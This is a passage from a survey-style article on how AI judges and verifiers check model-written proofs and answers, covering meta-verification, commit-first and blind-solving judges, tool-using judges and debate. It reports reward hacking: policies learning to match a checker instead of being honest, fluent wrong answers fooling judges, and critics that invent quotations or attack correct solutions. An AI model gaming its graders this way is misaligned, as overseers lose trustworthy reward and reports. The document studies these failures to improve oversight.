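When Shao and colleagues asked the proof writer to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of its reward. The proof writer, which is the policy here, writes a proof, then an analysis of that proof with a score. The checker scores the proof and, acting as meta-verifier, grades the analysis:

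reward = format × [0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × grade of the analysis]

Here are the rewards when the format is right and the analysis gets the top grade:

| Checker's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *OPD Before RL*, claims of success raised the reward because the judge took them as evidence about the answer. Here the policy's claim is a prediction that is tested against the checker's score. A policy that claims success for a failed proof loses the 0.24 it could have earned by describing the real faults. The proof has more weight than the assessment, so an honest assessment can't make up for a failed proof. Together they earn 0.24, less than half of what a partly successful proof earns even with a false claim.

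All of this depends on the checker scoring correctly. If the checker misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, a policy that claims success gets the full reward, while one that reports the error and scores itself 0 gets only 0.76. The policy therefore learns to predict the checker's score, which is the same as honesty only where the checker is accurate. The formula also doesn't reward expressions of doubt. If a policy expects a score of 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise, it gets the highest average reward by claiming 1.

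With large amounts of computation, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the checker's assessment. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs, although the paper gives no count. The paper also doesn't compare this system with one trained without meta-verification or rewarded self-assessment, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

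### Repeating the check

Shao and colleagues rely on repetition to find missed faults. When they label new proofs without experts, the checker writes several independent analyses of each proof. The meta-verifier then assesses each fault-reporting analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most assessments confirm it. If enough valid analyses share the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis that reports a fault is valid, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

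Suppose each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault. At least one of 8 analyses will then find it 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. But if the checker consistently overlooks a fault, more analyses won't help. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next version of the checker learns from that label to accept it.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) also combine review and repetition, without training any model. One copy of a language model writes a solution, and another lists the solution's critical errors and gaps in a bug report. An optional step reviews the report and deletes any item that isn't a fault. The model then revises its solution, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes five checks.

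The review of the bug report can remove an invented fault but isn't designed to add a missed one, so the repeated checks have to catch omissions. An invented fault also does less damage here than in training, because handling it takes some extra computation but no model learns from it. If the solver disagrees with a criticism, it is instructed to reword the solution so that the checker won't misunderstand it again.

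The pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The same models earned 21% to 38% of the points when they instead chose the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang observed that the checker seldom missed critical errors and that another run usually caught those it did miss. They also found that it sometimes reported gaps too trivial for a mathematician to care about. But they didn't measure the checker's error rates or test the pipeline without the review step, so its success is weak evidence of how well the review works.

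### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often checkers miss or invent faults in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. Part of their benchmark consists of 888 proofs that language models wrote for university and doctoral-level problems. Experts checked each proof and marked the first fatal error, meaning one that invalidates the whole argument, and any smaller errors before it.

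One proof in the benchmark tries to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It has a small mistake in a sign convention at step 5. The fatal error comes at step 9, where the proof assumes that a shortest curve exists, having shown only that such a curve must be a circle if it exists. A checker that rejects the proof because of the sign mistake reaches the right verdict but misses the fatal error.

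To detect such cases, gpt-oss-120b compares each critique with the experts' notes. A correct rejection scores 1 if it names all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few unfounded criticisms, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. A wrong verdict scores 0. The table shows results for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, including reasons |
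|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |

GPT-5.5's correct rejections score 0.75 on average (55.1/73.3). This could mean that the model found the fatal error in nearly all of these proofs but missed something smaller, or that it missed the fatal error in as many as half and gave perfect critiques of the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 averages 0.92, so it usually gives good reasons when it rejects an invalid proof, but it rejects few invalid proofs. None of these figures covers models released after July 2026.

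Checking named faults could correct only the wrong rejections among these mistakes. In this benchmark, a checker accepts a proof by listing no errors, so a wrong acceptance leaves a meta-verifier nothing to examine. Kong and colleagues counted 112 wrong acceptances and 95 wrong rejections by GPT-5.5, so even perfect meta-verification could correct at most 95 of its 207 wrong verdicts. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B wrongly accepted 251 proofs and wrongly rejected 17, so at most 17 of its 268 wrong verdicts, about 6%, could be corrected this way.

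In nearly all of its wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, treating conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Such a fault may exist in the text without justifying rejection, so a meta-verifier has to judge how serious the fault is as well as whether it exists.

The researchers also trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a checker, with the four-level score as its reward. It rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% when the reward depended on the verdict alone, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. The improvement is still plausible, because the experts' notes list errors that a critique may have missed, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such list. However, a critique that rejects an invalid proof for invented reasons still earns 0.5 under the four-level score,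 while it earns nothing under DeepSeek's rules.

Running the checker eight times and accepting a proof only if every run accepted it reduced the false-positive rate from 23% to 15%. If the runs had missed faults independently, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight, so the checker evidently tends to miss the same faults each time. DeepSeek's automatic labels and the five checks in the IMO pipeline therefore probably protect less than a calculation assuming independence would suggest.

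### Looking for what a critique leaves out

Sun and colleagues chose training pairs using automated checks, including a separate one for omissions. They treated each critique as a decision certificate, an argument meant to support a choice between two answers, and scored it from 0 to 1 on soundness, coverage and decision support.

Soundness depends on whether the answers support the critique's claims and whether its conclusions follow from those claims. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. For coverage, a language model that hasn't seen the critique lists up to six important issues in the two answers, and the score depends on how many of these the critique correctly addresses.

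Decision support is calculated as if every criterion the critique leaves unsettled favoured the other answer. For general chat, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. If a critique establishes that answer A is better on correctness and following instructions but doesn't mention the rest, the worst-case margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. This becomes a score of 0.60 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the critique established only that A is more correct, the score would be 0.30.

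In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, and answer B gives about five minutes. Two critiques prefer A, but one calls B's five minutes factually correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation. Both critiques score 1.00 for decision support, since their stated reasons all favour A. The mistaken critique scores 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage, compared with 0.94 and 1.00 for the other.

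The researchers edited 2,000 critiques to find out which faults each score detects, and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05. The combined score is the cube root of the product of the three individual scores.

| Change to the critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence added in place of real evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
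| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Soundness, the closest of the three to meta-verification, catches nine in ten inventions but fewer than a third of omissions. Coverage catches about twice as many omissions, but the combined score still misses a third of them. The combined score also raises false alarms, falling in 16.5% of cases when the researchers added a true point in favour of the losing answer and in 20.5% when they added true but irrelevant details.

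Coverage only checks a critique against the issues on a list, which may be incomplete. On 500 examples with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the lists, found about 29% of the issues that people had identified. GPT-4o found 30% at nearly 17 times the price. A critique that misses a fault can therefore still get full marks for coverage if the list omits that fault too.

Training on these scores made critiques more responsive to what the answers contained. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. After training, their judge built on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of that issue 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before. The share of critiques that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%.

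Rahman and colleagues instead had a model review its own work when they prepared training data for their process reward models. Qwen3-32B checked a solution step by step, then critiqued its own check, looking for errors it had missed and correct steps it had marked wrong. A third prompt merged the check and the critique into one text. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this review also looks for faults that haven't been named, but the model has to find errors it has just overlooked.

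Reviewing the checks brought small gains. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, reward models trained on single checks scored 63.9 without written rationales and 59.8 with them. Reviewing the checks raised these scores to 65.8 and 62.1. A majority vote on each step over 16 independent checks raised them further, to 67.5 and 65.7, but took more computation than one check and its review.

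In a fairer test of the review, the researchers took 16 checks, used a vote on the overall verdict to select one, and then had the model review it. Compared with the vote alone, adding the review raised the score from 66.6 to 66.9 for reward models without rationales and lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for those with rationales. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show a benefit.

### Is checking a fault easier than finding it?

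Shao and colleagues state that checking named faults is easier than finding them from scratch, and that language models need fewer examples to learn it. The paper gives no measurements to support either claim, but there is a good argument for the first. A checker may have to examine every step to find a fault, but when the fault is already named, it can go straight to the step in question. In the train example, the meta-verifier can dismiss the invented conversion by reading one sentence.

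The gap between 90.5% for invented evidence and 64.1% for omissions in Sun and colleagues' experiment fits this argument, although the two figures came from different methods. In AdvancedMathBench, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time when it compared critiques with experts' notes, but it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs on its own. Comparing a critique with notes on known faults was thus much easier for the model than judging a proof alone, but these results don't show that it could judge a named fault without the notes.

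Some named faults are also hard to check. If a critique objects that step 7 doesn't follow from step 6, the meta-verifier may have to prove the step or find a counterexample, which can be as hard as the original problem. Checking is easiest when a critique misquotes the answer or gets a sum wrong. A reward model trained against a meta-verifier might therefore learn to make vague objections that are hard to refute. None of these papers tests for this behaviour, but reward models have already exploited comparisons with human critiques by adding and repeating criticisms.

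### Who checks the meta-verifier

A meta-verifier can make mistakes too, and so can a third model added to check it. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on mathematicians' grades, so trust in it ultimately depends on those grades. Later in training, however, one model wrote the proofs, checked them and judged the checks. If that model misunderstands a theorem, it could make the same mistake in all three roles, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a proof is right.

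Experts who regularly grade a fresh sample of critiques could detect such shared mistakes. They should also grade critiques that approve an answer, because a sample of reported faults would miss every fault the critiques failed to mention. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so persuasive wording can't get an error accepted. But someone has to translate the proof into that language first, and there is no equivalent for medical advice or a letter.

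The work required depends on how often developers repeat the checks. One meta-verification per critique is manageable during training, but repeated checks multiply quickly. Suppose a checker writes eight analyses of a proof, six of them report faults, and the meta-verifier examines each of those six eight times. A single label then takes 56 generated texts, made up of 8 analyses and 48 meta-verifications. For its hardest competition problems, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem, and then ran up to 16 rounds of revision. Human review also takes a lot of work. Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 expert annotations to train their checker, and for each one an expert had to work through a whole proof, including the parts that no critique had questioned.

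## Making the judge answer before it grades

A meta-verifier checks only the faults that a critique names, so it misses any error the critique leaves out. A judge can catch such an error if it has worked out its own answer. If it has already written 11:05 for the train question, an answer of 10:55 doesn't match, however well it reads. Commit-first judging requires the judge to write its own solution before it may use the answer being graded. Blind solving is stricter because it hides the answer until the judge has solved the problem.

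*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of an error that a judge should catch if it solves the problem before grading. Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville. The policy calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, forgot to double it and gave Sun City 1,550 people. A weak judge gave this fluent answer a score of 0.68 and accepted it. A judge that had first worked out 5,500 for Roseville and 12,000 for Sun City would have detected the error.

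### Telling the judge to recompute is not enough

Developers sometimes ask a judge to solve the problem before grading the answer, as in a prompt from *Do Before You Judge* (2025). Zhou tested this approach on the convincing wrong answers from the self-play experiment, instructing Qwen3-4B to solve each problem before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

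In commit-first judging, the judge still saw the graded answer in the prompt, but it had to write its own final answer in a form a program could read. It could accept the graded answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. Both tests used 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted only about one wrong answer. But a Llama judge also improved. Its false-positive rate fell to 3.5% over three runs, and its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

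Blind solving gave almost the same result on the full set of 1,319 questions. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers the policy produced before training, 1.0% of the wrong answers it produced after training, and 97% of the correct answers.

Zhou concludes that a visible answer anchors the judge by pulling its reasoning towards that answer, and that committing first removes this influence. That is plausible, but commit-first judging also replaced a score with a matching rule, and it may have given the judge more tokens to reason with. The scoring judge had 256 tokens, while the blind solver in a later experiment had 2,048 and could reason at length. Without reasoning, this model gets only about a fifth of these problems right. Testing a recompute prompt with the same matching rule and token limit would show how much of the improvement comes from committing first.

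*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem. Zhou's results suggest that this ability is necessary but a judge doesn't always use it. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems, yet it accepted most wrong answers when asked to score them.

### The judge's error rate as a ceiling

Let S be the judge's own final answer and A the answer being graded. The judge accepts only if S = A. If A is wrong and S matches it, S must be wrong too, so:

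false-positive rate = P(S = A | A is wrong) ≤ P(S is wrong | A is wrong)

If A has no influence on S, the right-hand side is the judge's ordinary error rate on those problems. This gives Zhou's independence bound:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

At 93% accuracy, a judge that compared answers with its own independent solutions could reach at most 7%. The judge given the recompute prompt reached 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been making this comparison. It may have copied the answer's reasoning or skipped the calculation.

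The measured rate of 1.2% is well below the ceiling because two solvers that are both wrong often reach different numbers. Dividing 0.012 by 0.07 suggests that when the judge was wrong, its answer matched the policy's wrong answer about one time in six. Matches are more common when there are fewer possible answers. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, a wrong judge would match a given wrong option a third of the time. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passenger reaches her office by 11:20, it would match every time, and the false-positive rate would equal the judge's full error rate.

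The 7% is also an average over all problems, but the bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong, which are probably harder. In Zhou's main experiment, the policy got 79% of problems wrong, so the judge's error rate on those was at most 0.07/0.79, or 8.9%. If a better policy got only 10% wrong, and all the judge's mistakes were on those problems, its error rate on them would be 70%.

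Even then, few wrong answers would earn a reward. With blind solving, the judge can accept a wrong answer only on a problem that it got wrong itself, so:

pass rate − accuracy ≤ share of all problems the judge gets wrong

For this judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 7 percentage points, compared with the 73.5 points Zhou measured when the judge scored answers. A policy that learned to reproduce all the judge's answers, including its mistakes, would have a pass rate of 100% and an accuracy of 93%. Grading against the judge's own answers also limits what a strong policy can learn, because the judge rejects correct answers to problems it got wrong.

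### Blind solving as the training reward

Zhou then repeated the self-play training with the blind solver's verdict as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. When the judge's scores were the reward, the false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%.

The result was similar with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. The false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs, and the pass rate almost matched the true accuracy. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of the three inflated Gemma runs when it scored them, but only 0.5% and 1.0% of the same answers when it solved the problems blind.

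Accuracy did not rise for either policy. Qwen's stayed roughly flat, while Gemma's started at 24.2% and ended at 21.1%, 25.8% and 23.1% in the three runs. Zhou comments that a reward signal doesn't create capability, but the training also lasted only two iterations, and the Qwen policy wasn't allowed to reason at length. Even rewarding correct answers directly raised that policy's accuracy by only three points. In the longer runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), rewarding correct answers raised a policy's accuracy on competition mathematics from a little under 67% to 77.3%. An accurate reward can evidently improve a policy, so blind solving might do so too in a longer run.

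Blind solving takes more compute per question than a quick score. But the solution doesn't depend on the answer being graded, so the judge can use one solution to grade a whole group of answers. However, a mistake in that solution affects the rewards for the entire group. With commit-first judging, the judge has to write a new solution for every answer, because the answer is already in the prompt.

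### Judges that can't solve the problem

Two correct programs can look different, so the matching rule doesn't work for code. In Zhou's programming test, the judge instead wrote a sketch of its own algorithm before grading the 16 programs for each problem. In a variant, it wrote a complete program. The table shows the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate of the programs it selected.

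| Qwen3 judge | No commitment | Sketch first | Complete program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| 4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| 14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Writing a solution before grading helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but hurt the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Even the larger judges had a gap of about 0.2. The independence bound doesn't cover this test, because the judge still had to read a different program to decide whether it worked. For single programs, the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap fell to zero, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in that figure.

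A wrong solution can also make a judge reject good work. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), language models marked students' physics answers using a correct solution, a deliberately false one, or none. The average marking error was about 4% to 12% of the available marks with the correct solution or none, and about 29% to 60% with the false one. The models often gave correct answers almost no marks because those answers differed from the false solution. The researchers supplied the false solutions, but a judge might rely just as much on a wrong solution it wrote itself.

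This is likely to happen in specialist subjects. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of wrong answers when it had the correct answer and 45.7% when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 17.0% and 58.0%. A judge's own solution could replace the answer key only if the judge can do the calculations. These may be difficult, since only about a fifth of the answers it was grading were correct.

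### Verifiers trained to solve, and judges that run code

Training can combine solving and grading in one model. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Gemma models on written checks of solutions and on correct solutions to problems:

L = L_check + λ · L_solve

Both terms are ordinary next-token losses, and λ sets the weight of the solving examples. The verifier writes a check of each step and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 checks. Adding solving examples improved the verifiers on every task, but adding too many made them worse.

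In one problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. A proposed solution gave the price of the pair as $8. A scalar reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier worked out the correct price, $16, and gave the solution 0.0015. When a verifier picked the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of school arithmetic problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

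The verifier works out each expected step while it can see the solution, and its verdict doesn't have to follow from what it wrote, so this is not quite commit-first judging. Zhang and colleagues tested using the verifier to select among solutions and left reinforcement learning against it for future work, so it is unknown whether a policy could learn to mislead it.

Some calculations are easier to do with a program. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges that can write and run Python code before giving a verdict. One prompt asks for a letter written entirely in capitals that uses O at least 40 times. The trained judge ran a program that counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, but also found lower-case text in the second, so it chose the first. Untrained Qwen3-8B counted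 by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second response, claiming that 20 was more than 23.

The reward for the judge depends on the correct verdict and on working code:

reward = verdict × (0.1 + 0.9 × valid)

The verdict term is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The valid term is 1 if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict with broken code earns only 0.1. For chat and safety prompts, the judge gets full credit only if it doesn't use code.

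Giving a judge the tool without this training hardly helped on one test and lowered its score on another. On PPE's correctness pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% without code, 65.7% with it and 75.7% after training. On a test of judging whether answers follow instructions, it scored 61.3% without code, 52.5% with it and 68.9% after training. A judge trained on the same data without code did worse than the one trained with code on reasoning and instruction-following, but slightly better on chat and safety.

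A policy's answer can't make a program miscount letters, but the judge decides what to run after reading the answer, so a misleading answer could still lead it to test the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues leave training a policy with these judges for future work. When the judges selected among finished answers to difficult programming and mathematics problems, they did 3.9 to 6.7 points better than the reward model RRM.

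### Debate: a rival with a reason to find errors

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides. The rival supplies critiques that the judge might not think of, which could help most when the judge can't solve the problem itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Judges were more accurate with debate on all types of task. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges were also much better at recognising a wrong choice if a rival argued against it.

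Debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer the question alone, except when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters. The smallest judge in Zhou's programming test may also have relied too much on its own solutions.

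*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models and shows more clearly when a rival helps. A critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed answer before a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. In the other two, it made no significant difference, and the judges did much less checking once a critic was involved. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure both conditions before training. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

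One successful pairing used Gemini 3 Flash to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro on visual logic puzzles. Working alone, the judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles and the stronger model 62.5%. If the judge solved each puzzle before seeing the stronger model's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own, it would accept at most about one in five of the correct ones (0.125/0.625). With a critic, the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, rose by 14 points.

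These were fixed tests, so the critics had no chance to learn what persuades a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes for the solution gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when correct answers earned the reward. The critic also kept the judge reliable for longer. Without it, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic.

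The researchers rewarded critics for winning votes, even when the solution was right. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable. The researchers also report that critics in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues exploited the judge with spurious objections.

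In a debate, a judge that has to grade the final answer may still need to solve the problem after a critic finds a flaw, because a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design. Requiring the judge to write its own answer before it reads the criticism might make it harder for the critic to mislead the judge, provided the judge can solve the problem, but they did not test this.

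### What a judge could commit to for an essay or advice

An essay has no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit in advance to a rubric or to tests that a program can run, but did not try either on essays or advice. For a rubric, the judge would list what a good answer must contain before reading the one it has to grade. That would stop a policy from persuading the judge to adopt criteria that suit its answer, such as requirements the user never set.

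Setting the criteria in advance would not stop the judge from misapplying them. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics existed before the policy wrote its answers, but the judges still gave credit for criteria the answers only partly met. The independence bound depends on a comparison that needs no judgement, such as whether two numbers are equal. To decide whether an essay "addresses the main objection", the judge has to interpret the text, and the text can mislead it. Requiring a quotation for each criterion would make some of these decisions easier to check.

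Having the judge write down specific facts before it reads any answer could keep more of the protection. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The judge could write that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the person should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. An answer that calls ibuprofen safe would then contradict the judge's notes, however reassuring it sounded. This would cover only the facts the judge wrote down, and an error in its notes would count against good advice.

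When a judge grades writing based on a document, it should probably take the facts for its own answer from that document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges of three levels of ability had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587 without the source document (chance is 0.5), and the strongest was hardly better than the weakest. With the document, every judge scored at least 0.775. A judge without the document would have had little to base an answer on, so asking it to answer first would probably not have closed this gap.

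Many essays can also be good in ways the judge didn't anticipate. A judge that outlines an essay about the causes of a war and then rewards answers for resembling its outline will penalise a sound argument it hadn't considered. It could instead write down beforehand only the dates, quotations and other facts that any good essay must get right, and grade the argument separately, but persuasive writing could still inflate the grade for the argument. A letter to a friend who has lost his job may contain hardly any such facts, so almost all of its grade would depend on how it reads to the judge.
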